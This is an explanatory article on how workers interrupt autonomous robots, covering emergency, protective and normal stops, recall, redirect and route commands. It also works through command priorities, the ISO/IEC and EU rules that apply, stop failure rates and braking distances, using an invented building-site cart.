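# How workers stop, recall and redirect autonomous robots

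## What stopping, recalling and redirecting a robot involve

An autonomous robot plans its own movements within a task people have set, instead of repeating one fixed motion or being steered by a person. Such robots now work near people in warehouses, hospitals, factories and restaurants and on building sites, and those people sometimes have to interrupt them. An override is a human command that takes precedence over what the robot was about to do. Three invented situations show how overrides differ in what they have to change.

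A cart loaded with pipe fittings drives down a warehouse aisle towards an electrician's ladder. Its laser scanner sweeps one flat plane just above the floor and has missed the ladder's narrow feet. A colleague who sees the coming collision needs the cart to stand still within about a second. She does not care where it was going or how long it will take to get it moving again.

Suppose a cart leaves the stores for the assembly line with the wrong box of bolts. It is driving well and nobody is in danger, but its task has to change. If the storekeeper hits the red button, the cart stops in the middle of an aisle with the wrong bolts still on it, and whoever restarts it may send them on to the line. A recall instead ends or suspends the errand and brings the robot back with its load.

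Another cart has waited ten minutes at a corridor blocked by pallets, and its map shows no other way through. Builders opened a ramp around the corner that morning. Everyone on the shift knows about the ramp, but it is out of range of the cart's sensors. Stopping the cart would achieve nothing because it is already standing still, and its errand is the right one. A redirect, a command that changes a robot's destination or path while it is under way, helps only if the cart has a usable path to switch to. This cart has none until someone tells it about the ramp. A route instruction is information like this, about a passage or closure that is missing from the robot's map and that its sensors cannot establish.

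### The robots in question

Wheeled carts carry goods from place to place. Older ones, called automatic guided vehicles, follow a fixed guide path, while newer ones steer by a map and can drive round obstacles. *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a chapter of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) manual for its inspectors, calls the newer carts industrial mobile robots and notes that they can work alone or in fleets.

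Arms stand on a fixed base and move a gripper or tool through the space around them. An arm's size is a poor guide to how dangerous it is, and OSHA warns that even one with a payload of 3 kilograms can be used in very dangerous applications. A mobile arm is mounted on a cart so that it can travel between workstations. Legged robots, including humanoids, can climb steps that stop a cart, but many need power to balance and fall when they lose it.

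### Where each command enters the machine

Sensors on the cart with the bolts measure the distance to walls and shelves and count the turns of the wheels. Software compares those readings with a stored map to calculate the cart's position. A planner stores the errand (collect a box at the stores, deliver it to the line) and computes a path across the map to the next stop. Motor control turns the path into wheel speeds and corrects them many times a second. A robot arm works in much the same way, but it has joints instead of wheels and often uses a taught program instead of a map.

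The safety controller is separate from this chain and much simpler. It takes signals from stop buttons, safety scanners and speed sensors, and it can apply the brakes or cut power to the motors without using the robot's map or task. The *Safety FAQ* from Universal Robots, a Danish maker of robot arms, describes one way to make such a system dependable, in which two independent channels monitor each other so that a single fault cannot disable the safety function.

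Different commands go to different parts of the robot. An emergency stop goes to the safety controller and has to work even if the planner has crashed. A recall goes to the planner and replaces the errand. A redirect also goes to the planner, where it changes the destination or the path. A route instruction goes to the map, and the planner can then find the ramp by its usual method. In a takeover, a person steers the robot directly for a while before handing control back, and those steering commands go more or less straight to motor control.

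This matters when deciding what a button may rely on. Planners and maps usually run in ordinary software, and commands often reach them over a wireless network, where a message can arrive seconds late or not at all. A late message means an extra walk for somebody in the case of the wrong bolts, but it is useless in the case of the ladder. A "stop" button on a tablet is therefore an emergency stop only if its signal reaches the safety controller by a route that engineers have built and tested for that purpose.

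A command to the planner also should not switch off the safety controller. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which takes effect on 20 January 2027, requires the control system of autonomous mobile machinery to perform its safety functions by itself even when a remote supervisor orders an action. So a cart returning to the stores after a recall must still stop if somebody steps in front of it.

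Some newer robots replace some or all of the planner with a learned policy, a neural network that turns sensor data and instructions into movements. A recall and a route instruction may then both go to the same network, and there may be no map entry to correct. The safety controller can remain outside the network, and it must do so for an emergency stop.

### Emergency stop, protective stop, normal stop and pause

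"Stop" covers four different things on a robot, and mixing them up causes a good deal of trouble in specifications.

A person starts an emergency stop with one deliberate action, such as hitting the red button when a robot arm closes on a colleague's sleeve. The International Organization for Standardization's *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015) requires the stop to be available at all times and to override every other function in every operating mode, without impairing protective functions such as the release of trapped people. The stop must hold until someone deliberately resets it by hand. The reset permits a restart but must not cause one.

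ISO 13850 also calls the emergency stop a complementary measure and forbids designers to use it as a substitute for safeguards. A cart must be safe even when no one is watching it, but in the ladder example safety depended on a colleague who happened to be looking.

A safety device triggers a protective stop automatically, for example when a cart's scanner detects a foot in the zone ahead of the wheels. Universal Robots calls its version a safeguard stop and lets the installer choose whether the robot resumes by itself once the zone is clear or waits for a manual reset.

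A normal stop shuts a robot down in ordinary use, for instance at the end of a shift. The 2025 edition of the industrial robot standard, ISO 10218, introduced it as a separate safety function. Matthias Umbreit, who works on ISO's robotics committee, gives two reasons in IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. The robot should come to rest safely, without accidentally releasing its load, and people should have less cause to misuse the emergency stop as an off switch.

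A pause is a temporary halt in which the robot keeps its task and can resume without a restart procedure. For example, a nurse taps the screen of a delivery cart so that a bed can pass, and half a minute later the cart drives on. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), which is part 1 of ISO 10218, has separate clauses for emergency, protective and normal stops but none for a pause. In many robots a pause is only a command to the planner, so it does not protect someone who reaches under a motionless arm. That person needs what the standard calls a monitored standstill, in which the arm holds its position while the safety controller checks that it stays there.

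### Stop categories and performance levels

A stop's name describes what starts it, while its stop category describes what happens to the motion and power afterwards. The categories come from *Safety of machinery* (2021), the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the electrical equipment of machines, usually cited as IEC 60204-1. Universal Robots' *Glossary* describes how an arm behaves in each category, and a cart whose brakes clamp when power fails behaves similarly.

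| Stop category | Power | An arm | A cart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut at once | Each joint brakes as fast as possible, and the arm can leave its programmed path | The motors go dead and the brakes clamp; the wheels may skid and the load may shift |
| 1 | Cut after a controlled stop | The arm slows down along its path and loses power when it stands still | The motors slow the wheels, then the brakes hold and the power goes off |
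| 2 | Stays on after a controlled stop | The motors hold the arm in place while the safety controller monitors its position | The cart stands with live motors, ready to drive on once the cause of the stop has gone |

Category 0 removes power soonest, but that can be dangerous. An arm may leave its path and hit something the path avoided, and a cart may brake so hard that it throws a stack of boxes at the person it was stopping to protect. The aim is a safe state, the condition in which a stopped robot poses the least danger, and sometimes the robot needs to stay powered to be in that state. Universal Robots' arms use category 1 for the emergency stop and category 2 for the safeguard stop. They use category 0 or 1 when the arm exceeds a safety limit or the system detects a fault.

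The names for stops are used less consistently than the categories. The same company's *Glossary* uses "protective stop" for the category 0 stop after a fault, while its *Safety FAQ* uses it for the category 2 stop that a scanner triggers. A buyer is better off asking what triggers each stop and what happens to the power than relying on the name.

A performance level is a grade from a (lowest) to e (highest) for how reliably the safety-related parts of a control system carry out a safety function under foreseeable conditions. Each safety function, such as the emergency stop, gets its own grade.

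According to IBF Solutions, ISO 10218-2:2025 sets defaults for a complete robot installation of level c for the emergency stop and the stricter level d for the protective stop. The protective stop's level is probably higher because people rely on that stop every time they walk into the robot's area, whereas the emergency stop is there for when other measures have failed. Designers may depart from the defaults if they carry out and document a fuller risk assessment. Universal Robots certifies both stops on its arms at level d.

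In a data sheet entry such as "PL d, Category 3", Category 3 means the safety system is designed so that a single fault cannot cause the loss of the safety function. It is easy to confuse with the stop categories, which are unrelated and end at 2.

### Who writes the rules

ISO is a federation of national standards bodies, and it works with the IEC on electrical matters. Their standards become binding mainly through national law and through contracts. Universal Robots notes that many countries require compliance with ISO 10218-1 or a national version of it. Five standards matter most for stopping, and these are their editions as of October 2026:

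- ISO 13850 sets out what an emergency stop must do on almost any machine. The third edition, from 2015, is current, though ISO has had it under periodic review since October 2025.
- IEC 60204-1 covers the electrical equipment of machines and defines the stop categories. The sixth edition, from 2016 with an amendment of 2021, is current. IEC is preparing a seventh, which passed its committee stage in February 2026.
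- ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, chiefly arms. Part 1 deals with the robot itself and part 2 with the finished installation, including its tool and guarding. Both date from 2025.
- ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, and so most of the carts in warehouses and factories. ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023) is the current edition.
- ISO 13482 covers robots that serve people outside industry. The edition in force is ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), on personal care robots. Its replacement, ISO's *Robotics*, widens the scope to service robots in commercial use but was still a final draft in June 2026.

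A standard for a particular kind of machine takes precedence over a general one where the two differ, so for a robot arm ISO 10218 applies rather than ISO 13850. Robots that fit no single standard are harder cases. ISO 10218-1 does not cover the hazards of mobility when an arm is mounted on a mobile platform, or service robots in places open to the public. A factory buying a mobile arm therefore has to consult ISO 10218 for the arm and ISO 3691-4 for the base, and then ask who has assessed the two together.

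IBF Solutions reports that the European Union listed both parts of ISO 10218:2025 as harmonised standards on 7 September 2026. A manufacturer who follows them can now presume that the machine meets the legal requirements they cover. But the listing falls under the old Machinery Directive, which the Machinery Regulation replaces in January 2027, so anyone ordering a robot for delivery after that should check how the new law treats the standards. Universal Robots still certifies its arms to the 2011 edition and is aiming for January 2027 to certify them to the 2025 edition. In the United States, OSHA's manual refers inspectors to the 2011 edition and its 2012 American counterpart.

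## Deciding which interruptions a robot must accept

Before choosing a robot's controls, the people specifying it should list the events that will require someone to interrupt it. For each event, they should then decide on the command, who may give it, how fast it must act, and the state in which it must leave the robot, its load and its task. A team that starts from the controls a supplier offers may not notice that one is missing until a worker needs it, for example when a cart is in a corridor with the wrong box. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz et al., 2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, follows a similar order for human control, covering risks and objectives before technical measures.

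A hypothetical cart carries tools and fittings around one floor of an unfinished building. It drives at 1.2 metres per second, about walking pace, with a load of 35 kilograms. If a command takes one second to arrive, the cart travels 1.2 metres before it begins to brake, and a ten-second delay increases that to 12 metres. The floor changes daily as walls go up and crews pour concrete where the cart drove the day before.

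The list is for things that people can see or know and the cart cannot. It leaves out the many events that the cart handles alone. For example, when the cart's scanner detects a wheelbarrow, it triggers a protective stop automatically.

### Interventions and emergency stops

Workers can give a robot a range of commands milder than an emergency stop. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, calls them interventions. The idea comes from a 2017 article by Herrmann and Albrecht Schmidt, which defined an intervention as a user action that temporarily changes the behaviour of an automated process.

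One example is a car that parks itself. A driver who sees a group of small children coming pauses the parking, waits until they have passed and lets the car continue. An emergency stop would have ended the process and required a restart procedure. During an intervention, the automatic system stays active in the background, ready to take over again.

Herrmann sorts interventions into six levels by how much planning they demand of the person. The right-hand column below applies them to the cart.

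| Level | What the person does | On the cart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interrupts the process and lets it resume | Pauses the cart while two people carry a door past |
| 2 | Takes over detailed control for a while | Steers the cart off a cable cover on which it is stuck |
| 3 | Changes data, a threshold or a rule for the time being | Marks a corridor as closed until the floor has dried |
| 4 | Changes a threshold or rule to see what happens | Makes the cart wait longer at blockages and watches whether deliveries speed up |
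| 5 | Changes a rule for a period in the future | Bars the cart from the east wing on Thursday morning |
| 6 | Influences several processes and allows for side effects | Holds three carts back so that a large delivery can use the lift |

A worker standing next to the cart needs levels 1 to 3, while the higher levels suit whoever plans the site's deliveries from a desk. Herrmann derived the order of the levels from a theory of how people plan and regulate their actions, and says he did not test it empirically. It is a reasonable guide to who will need training, but not a measured scale of difficulty.

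A recall does not fit this ladder well because it changes the cart's goal, while the examples above leave the goal unchanged. It fits better in Herrmann's parallel set of levels for single decisions, such as a warehouse system's order for more stock. The lowest of these levels are rejecting a decision or modifying it for the current case.

At every level, the change is temporary. The automatic process takes over again after a set time or a certain event, and people can clearly tell that it has. Herrmann uses the brake assistant in trucks to show what goes wrong otherwise. Cars joining a motorway sometimes pull in close ahead and trigger braking that the truck driver does not want, so some drivers switch the assistant off and occasionally forget to switch it back on. He proposes instead a button that suspends the assistant for a preset time and signals when it is working again.

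On the building floor, this means that a worker who closes a corridor also sets a time for the closure to end, because other people depend on it. Herrmann compares this to an office coffee machine with a knob for a stronger cup, where the next person should still get the usual coffee. Likewise, the next shift should find the cart behaving normally or see at once that somebody has changed something.

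Unlike a pause, which ends when a timer runs out, an emergency stop has to hold until someone resets it. Otherwise, the cart could drive off while a person was still lying in front of it.

Herrmann also warns against using interventions to make the same correction repeatedly. If workers close the same corridor every morning, somebody should change the map permanently, which he calls reconfiguration. He therefore wants the system to record each intervention and employees to note why they intervened.

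### Whether people avoid the emergency stop

Herrmann argues for interventions partly because people tend to avoid the emergency stop. It can cause a costly interruption and a slow restart, so they either let the process run or work around the machine in unplanned ways. This is plausible for the cart, since whoever presses its emergency stop may have to inspect the cart, reset it and restart the errand while a plumber waits for his fittings.

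But Herrmann gives no measurements for the claim, which is about people who want a machine to stop but do not press the button. His closest example, the truck drivers, is different because they switch off an automatic brake that acts when they do not want it to.

Matthias Umbreit's worry that people misuse the emergency stop as an off switch, however, suggests that some press it when there is no emergency. Workers could both do this and avoid the button in real danger because of the restart, if they use whichever control is least trouble at that moment. None of this evidence shows how often the restart makes a worker in danger hold back, so the claim is a plausible hypothesis. A site can check it by logging every press and asking, after each near miss, whether anyone considered pressing the button but decided not to.

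If the hypothesis is right, the remedy has a problem. When a cart has both a pause that is easy to undo and an emergency stop that is hard to reset, some people will press pause even when the cart is about to hit someone. If the pause is only a software command to the planner, someone could be hurt. A quick, simple reset makes the emergency stop less disruptive to use. The manufacturer can also wire the pause button on the cart's body to the safety controller, so that the cart stops just as dependably whichever button a frightened person presses.

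### The case for few commands

Each extra control is one more that people can confuse with another and must consider before they act. If someone hesitates for a second between two similar buttons, the cart travels another 1.2 metres. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, requires controls that people can operate "without hesitation or loss of time and without ambiguity". It also forbids manufacturers to overload operators with information.

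Some mix-ups between commands are much worse than others. Hitting the emergency stop when a pause would have done delays work by a few minutes. But if a worker taps "recall" when the cart is heading for a ladder, the cart may hit the ladder as it turns round. So designers should worry most about workers accidentally making the cart move when they want it to stay still.

Herrmann, by contrast, wants an interface to offer all the levels of intervention that suit the setting, although he suggests that one button could both start and end an intervention. However, a cart can have many commands with few buttons. Its body could carry a red emergency stop and one pause button of a different colour and shape. Once the cart has stopped, its screen could offer the recall, the redirect and the route instruction, since workers would then have time to read them.

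The Machinery Regulation allows one control to perform several actions if it clearly displays the action and, where necessary, requires a confirmation. That suits a menu on a stationary cart but not an emergency stop, which should have one effect and no confirmation. To use the menu, a worker beside the cart has to halt it for a few seconds, even just to change its destination. Most sites could probably accept that delay.

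### Eight events on a building floor

The table below works through the cart's list. The times are choices for this invented site and do not come from a standard.

| Event | Command | Who may give it | How fast | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cart is about to hit a ladder that its scanner has missed | Emergency stop | Anyone | At once | Standing with brakes on; load still on board; errand on hold until someone resets and restarts the cart |
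| Two people need to carry a door past | Pause | Anyone nearby | 1 second | Standing; load and errand unchanged; drives on after a tap, or after a minute if the way is clear |
| The cart has the wrong fittings | Recall | The storekeeper or whoever placed the order | 10 seconds | Driving back to the stores with the load; errand ended |
| The plumber who ordered the fittings has moved to another room | Redirect | Whoever placed the order | 10 seconds | Driving to the new room; load and order unchanged |
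| The corridor is blocked, and a new opening in the wall is not on the map | Route instruction | A worker who has checked the floor beyond the opening | 1 minute | Driving through the opening; load and errand unchanged; the opening stays on the map until the end of the shift |
| A crew has poured a floor that the cart's sensors cannot tell from a dry one | Route instruction | Anyone on the floor | 5 seconds | Taking another path or waiting; load and errand unchanged; the closure lapses at a set time |
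| A wheel is stuck on a cable cover | Takeover | A trained worker | A few minutes | Moving slowly under manual control, then back on its errand once the worker has checked the load |
| The fire alarm sounds and the cart is in an escape route | Redirect to a parking place | The site supervisor | 10 seconds | Parked clear of the route; load on board; errand on hold until the supervisor releases the cart |

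The times depend on what the cart can do before the command takes effect. The cart drives 6 metres in five seconds, so somebody who sees it closer than that to wet concrete should pause it first and report the closure afterwards. A recall that arrives ten seconds late adds about 20 seconds of driving, 12 metres out and 12 metres back, so an ordinary wireless network is good enough for recalls.

Many workers may order the cart to stand still, but few may send it somewhere, because a mistaken stop wastes time while a mistaken order to move can hurt someone. Similarly, anyone may close a floor to the cart, since the worst result is a detour. Only someone who has checked the floor may open it, because the cart's scanner can miss a hole.

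The last column often shows whether two commands are different. A recall sends the cart to the stores, as a redirect there would, but it also has to end the errand so that the storekeeper knows to start another. A supplier may offer to merge the two commands to save a button. The cart would then report a successful delivery when it reached the stores, and the plumber would never get the right fittings.

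The column also helps keep the list short. Suppose a foreman asks for a "gentle stop" because a box is sliding off the cart and hard braking would throw it. A pause that slows the cart smoothly already leaves it standing with its load on board, so the site only needs to specify how hard the cart may brake during a pause, rather than add a ninth row for a new command.

### Which command wins

Sooner or later two commands will conflict, or a command will conflict with what the cart's sensors detect. The table leads to these rules:

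1. **An emergency stop beats everything,** whoever presses it and whatever the cart is doing. That includes a takeover, because the person steering may be the one who has not seen the ladder.
2. **Obstacle detection beats every command that moves the cart.** A route instruction makes the new opening available to the planner. It does not make the cart drive through the opening if a wheelbarrow is standing there.
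3. **A command to stand still beats a command to go.** If one worker taps "pause" as another taps "resume", the cart stays where it is.
4. **Clearing an escape route beats any errand.** The fire alarm outranks both the plumber and the storekeeper.
5. **During a takeover only one person steers.** Recalls and redirects wait until that person hands control back, but anyone can still stop the cart.
6. **A recall beats a redirect.** The plumber's new room number is of no use if the fittings are wrong.
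7. **A closure beats an opening.** If two workers disagree about a passage, the cart treats it as closed until someone has checked.

If the storekeeper sends a recall while the cart is in an emergency stop in front of the ladder, the cart must not move. It also should not act on the recall automatically when someone resets it. The cart can show the waiting recall on its screen for the person restarting it to confirm.

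The order of rules 4 to 7 depends on the site. A hospital, for example, might need to prevent storekeepers from recalling a cart that is carrying urgent blood samples. The first three rules should hold for any robot of this kind, though a takeover sometimes requires a narrow exception to the second, because the cart may be stuck on the obstacle it has detected.

### What European law requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires manufacturers to fit machinery with one or more emergency stop devices. People must be able to see and reach these devices quickly, and the devices must stop the hazardous process as fast as possible without creating additional risks. Where necessary, the devices must also trigger protective movements, such as opening a gripper to free a hand. The rules on availability, reset and restart match those of ISO 13850.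 The regulation exempts hand-held and hand-guided portable machinery, and machines where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

The requirements for normal, operational and emergency stops are all in section 1.2.4 of the regulation's Annex III, but a later sentence in the annex excludes the "travelling function" of mobile machinery from that section. Read literally, the emergency stop clause covers a lifting platform on a cart but not the cart's driving. For driving, the annex requires self-propelled machinery to slow down, stop and stay put safely under all the loads, speeds, surfaces and slopes the manufacturer allows for. An autonomous machine must also either work inside a protected enclosure or carry devices that detect people and obstacles, or both if the risk assessment calls for it. A buyer who wants a red button that stops the wheels should therefore write it into the contract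 rather than rely on the emergency stop clause.

The regulation separately requires autonomous mobile machines, where relevant, to have a supervisory function that sends information and alerts to a remote supervisor. Through this function, the supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. These orders may work only while the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area (directly or, for instance, through cameras) and while the protective devices are operational. The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

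Parking the cart clear of an escape route fits that list. Recalling it because of wrong fittings or redirecting it to another room does not obviously fit. A manufacturer might argue that sending errands is a separate function of the fleet software, unrelated to supervision. The regulation's definition does not clearly settle the point, so anyone approving a cart with remote recall should get the manufacturer's interpretation in writing.

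Other clauses bear on the rest of the table:

- Operators may not change settings or rules where the change could lead to a hazardous situation. This limits Herrmann's third level. A worker may tell the cart to drive more slowly, but not shrink the zone in which its scanner triggers a stop.
- Where a machine has several control positions, using one must lock out the others, except for stop controls and emergency stops. For robot arms, ISO 10218-1 lists single point of control among the safety functions.
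- A machine may run with a protective device disabled only in a special mode. That mode must disable all other modes and allow hazardous movement only under reduced risk and while the operator keeps acting on the control. It must also prevent anything that happens at the sensors from setting off such movement. If a manufacturer cannot meet all these conditions together, other measures must make the working zone safe. This is the narrow exception for freeing a stuck cart.
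- If a person steers by remote control, the machine must stop automatically when that person loses control, when it receives a stop signal, when it detects a safety fault, or when no validation signal arrives within a set time.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act adds a requirement aimed at the software. The people overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it, with a stop button or a similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has changed when and how this requirement applies. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The high-risk requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

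Article 14 does not apply directly to the cart as a machine on either date. The Omnibus moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where most of the high-risk requirements do not apply directly. Instead, the European Commission must write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* concludes that a manufacturer will in principle not need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act.

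The new requirements will cover only AI that the Act classes as high-risk. Whether a machine component falls into that class depends on its purpose and what happens if it fails. A neural network that detects people and triggers the cart's protective stop has a safety function. Software that only picks the quickest corridor is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger somebody. Until the Commission's requirements apply, a cart with a learned policy has to meet the Machinery Regulation as it stands. The European Union already requires that machines with self-evolving behaviour can be corrected at all times to keep them safe, and that their control systems do not cause actions beyond the machine's defined task and movement space. A worker's route instruction to such a cart can therefore add a passage inside the area that the manufacturer has assessed, but should not be able to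 send the cart out of the building.

### The position in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of the Machinery Regulation, which requires manufacturers to show that a machine meets safety requirements before they sell it. Federal workplace law puts the duty mainly on employers, who must keep the workplace free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA enforces that duty and its own general rules on machinery, and it treats voluntary standards as a guide to which hazards the industry recognises. An American buyer who wants a robot to have a recall or redirect command, or to prioritise commands in a particular order, has to put that in the purchase contract.

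## The emergency stop, from button press to standstill

The cart on the building floor is heading for a ladder that its scanner has missed, and a plumber beside it hits the red button. Whether the cart hits the ladder now depends on a few switches, wires and springs and one simple computer. Details vary between makers, but on most carts and arms the stop goes like this:

1. **The contacts open.** Current flows through the button's contacts whenever the robot is running, and a press forces them apart. A broken wire or a loose plug interrupts the current too, so these faults stop the cart instead of quietly disabling the button.
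2. **Two channels carry the signal.** The button has two sets of contacts, each with its own wires to the safety controller. If one set sticks, the other still stops the cart. The controller detects that the two disagree and blocks a restart until somebody has repaired the fault.
3. **The safety controller switches its outputs.** It runs a short, fixed program and orders the stop whatever the planner is telling the motors to do.
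4. **The motors lose their torque.** This happens at once or after a controlled stop, depending on the stop category. The usual method, called safe torque off, prevents the power electronics from turning the motors but can leave the computers and sensors running.
5. **The brakes clamp.** An electromagnet holds the brakes open while the cart drives. When its current stops, springs press them shut.
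6. **The cart stands still,** and the button stays down until somebody releases it.

A controlled stop depends on the motors and their electronics, which may themselves have failed. Omron's HD-1500, a heavy warehouse cart, therefore cuts motor power even if the controlled stop fails, according to *Operational Safety*, a chapter of its safety manual. *Safety-rated Stop Function*, from the South Korean robot-arm maker Doosan Robotics, also gives the controlled stop as the default for an emergency, with an immediate torque cut as the alternative.

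The mechanical brakes on a cart from the Danish company MiR stop the cart while it is moving only when the safety system triggers an emergency stop. Because this happens rarely, the brakes can wear or rust without anyone noticing, so maintenance has to include testing them.

If the cart carries an arm, one press has to stop both machines. MiR's *Shared Emergency Stop* describes an interface for this, with two inputs that let the equipment on top stop the cart and two outputs that signal to that equipment when the cart is in emergency stop.

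### What ISO 13850 requires

The table applies the main requirements of ISO 13850 to the cart.

| Requirement | On the cart |
|---|---|
| A single human action starts the stop | One push, with no menu and no confirmation |
| The stop is always available and overrides all other functions in every mode | The button works during a delivery, a takeover or a repair run |
| The stop is category 0 or 1, depending on the risk assessment | The motors always end up without power |
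| The stop creates no additional hazards and needs no further action | The cart brakes gently enough to keep its load on board |
| Other safety functions keep working | A magnetic gripper, if there is one, stays powered and holds its load |
| Nobody has to consider the effects before pressing | The plumber does not need to know what the cart is carrying |
| The stop holds until a manual reset, and start commands have no effect in the meantime | A recall from the storekeeper does not move the cart |
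| The reset does not start the machine | The cart waits for a separate command |
| The stop supplements other protection and never replaces it | The cart still needs its scanner |

The rule that nobody should have to consider the effects of pressing the button is probably the hardest to satisfy. The plumber cannot tell whether hard braking would topple a stack of pipes, so the designer has to choose a braking rate that suits every load the cart may carry. A slow restart also undermines the rule, because people who know that pressing the button delays everyone by half an hour have an effect to consider, even if the stop itself is safe.

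### Inspection, reset and restart

The button stays latched down after the plumber presses it. ISO 13850 requires people to reset the stop by releasing the button itself, usually by twisting or pulling it. If the button is on the cart, a supervisor cannot clear the stop from a desk, so someone has to go to the cart and look.

The instructions must tell that person to inspect the machine before resetting it. Here the plumber checks that nobody is touching the cart or lying under it, that the load is secure and that the ladder is out of the way. Agilent's *Direct Drive Robot User Guide*, for a laboratory arm, tells users to remove any labware the arm may have dropped during the stop.

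Releasing the button only makes a restart possible. The worker must also press the ON button on the HD-1500 or the separate Restart button on MiR's cart. Without this second step, a cart could drive off and hit someone crouching next to it to twist the button out.

Software can break this rule even when the stop circuit works properly. *Releasing the emergency stop*, Robot House's instructions for a research robot at the University of Hertfordshire, warns that the robot's old destination may still be set after a stop, in which case the robot immediately tries to reach it. The instructions advise users to restart the navigation software if in doubt, but this depends on whoever resets the robot remembering to do it. It is safer to send the stop signal to the planner as well, for information only, so that the planner pauses the task and waits for a restart command.

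An emergency stop may also end the task for good. Agilent's users cannot resume a laboratory run after an emergency stop and must restart it from the beginning. A cart can usually continue its delivery, since the fittings are still on board and the plumber still needs them.

A3, the American trade association for automation, notes that a robot is less useful if a worker has to go and restart it, and that some newer carts restart automatically after a safety-rated stop. This makes sense for a protective stop, because the scanner can detect that a foot has moved away. According to its *Mobile Robot HD Safety Manual*, the HD-1500 waits at least two seconds after its scanner has stopped it, checks that it has room and drives round the obstacle. If it finds no way round, it gives up the job and waits for the fleet software to assign another. After an emergency stop, the cart has to wait for a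 person, because it cannot detect whether the plumber's reason for pressing the button has gone.

Before a mechanic repairing a cart reaches into its wheels, someone should disconnect the power and lock the switch, even if the emergency stop button is latched. A colleague who does not see the mechanic could release the button and restart the cart. ISO 13850 does not count the emergency stop as a way of preventing an unexpected start.

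### How often the stop fails

Doosan Robotics lists 2.87 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures an hour for its emergency stop, which it rates at performance level e. A dangerous failure is one that leaves the stop unable to work, so a broken wire that halts the robot does not count.

A rate of 2.87 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour means one in about 35 million hours, or about 4,000 years of continuous running for a single arm. A company running 4,000 such arms all the time should expect about one dangerous failure a year. Someone gets hurt only if they need the stop before anybody has found the fault.

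Manufacturers calculate such figures from component failure rates, the redundancy between channels and the share of faults that self-tests detect. The figures cover random hardware faults, but not an installer who wires the button wrongly or a worker who cannot find it.

| Function | Dangerous failures per hour | One failure in about | Performance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doosan, emergency stop | 2.87 × 10⁻⁸ | 35 million hours | e |
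| Doosan, protective stop, first manual | 1.78 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.6 million hours | d |
| Doosan, protective stop, second manual | 3.92 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.6 million hours | d |
| MiR, manual stop | 4.29 × 10⁻⁶ | 230,000 hours | b |

The two figures for Doosan's protective stop come from separate editions of its manual, so a buyer needs the one for the exact model. The last row comes from MiR's *Safety functions overview* and describes an ordinary stop button on the cart's control panel. Pressing it triggers a category 0 stop and the spring brakes, but its listed failure rate is about 150 times that of Doosan's emergency stop. This doesn't show which company builds the better robot, because MiR's cart has a separate emergency stop. It does show that an ordinary stop button wired to the safety controller can be less dependable than an emergency stop, even if it looks as good from the outside, so buyers should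 ask for the grade of each button.

### Keeping the planner out of the path

The button's signal should bypass the main computer, even though that computer already controls the motors and using it would save a circuit. If a software fault in the computer is driving the cart at the ladder, a stop command that passes through the same software may never take effect. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics* therefore requires every robot system to have an independent emergency stop as well as a protective stop.

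Delay is a problem even when the software is working correctly. A planner that normally responds in a few hundredths of a second may take a full second while it recalculates a long route.

The problem is worse with a learned policy, because a stop signal would be another input to the network and its effect would depend on the training. Developers cannot practically check that the signal would stop the robot for every image the cameras might deliver.

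Testing cannot practically show that a neural network is reliable enough for an emergency stop. If testers run a system for N hours without a failure, they can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about three in N hours. To show a rate of one failure in 35 million hours, they would need about 105 million hours of faultless running, or 12,000 years on one robot, and they would have to start again after retraining the network. Engineers can calculate the failure rate of a button, two circuits and a small fixed program because these have few enough parts to list the ways they can fail.

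The planner and the learned policy can still help to avoid emergencies, for instance by slowing down near people.

### How far the cart travels

After the plumber notices the danger, the cart keeps going at full speed while he reacts and while the signal passes through the controller. Only then does it begin to brake. The total distance is

d = v(t_person + t_control) + v²/(2a)

where v is the cart's speed, t_person the person's reaction time, t_control the delay in the controller and a the braking rate. The first term is speed multiplied by time. For the second, a cart that brakes steadily needs v/a seconds to stop and averages half its original speed on the way, so it covers v/2 × v/a, or v²/(2a).

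In this hypothetical example, the cart moves at 1.2 metres per second, the plumber takes 1.0 second to react, the control delay is 0.1 seconds and the cart brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared. The cart travels 1.2 metres while the plumber reacts, 0.12 metres during the control delay and 0.48 metres while braking, for a total of 1.8 metres.

Other conditions change the result:

- **A wet floor** that halves the braking rate doubles the braking distance. That adds 0.48 metres, for a total of about 2.3 metres.
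- **A ramp** that drops 5 centimetres per metre takes about 0.5 off the braking rate on the way down and adds about 0.23 metres.
- **Doubling the speed** to 2.4 metres per second increases the total to about 4.6 metres, because the braking distance quadruples.
- **Two extra seconds** to reach the button add 2.4 metres, more than all the other parts together.

The person's reaction accounts for two-thirds of the original 1.8 metres. Halving the control delay would save only 6 centimetres, so a faster safety controller rarely helps much on a cart this slow. Driving slowly near people and putting a button within their reach help more. Whoever approves the cart should replace the illustrative braking rate with one measured on the worst floor, with the load that gives the longest stop. Real brakes also take a moment to reach full force, which the formula leaves out unless the control delay includes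 it.

### Stopping by radio

A worker ten metres from the cart can't reach its stop button, but can use a radio stop worn on a belt or held in the hand. For example, FORT Robotics (2026) announced a wearable radio stop with a range of up to 200 metres.

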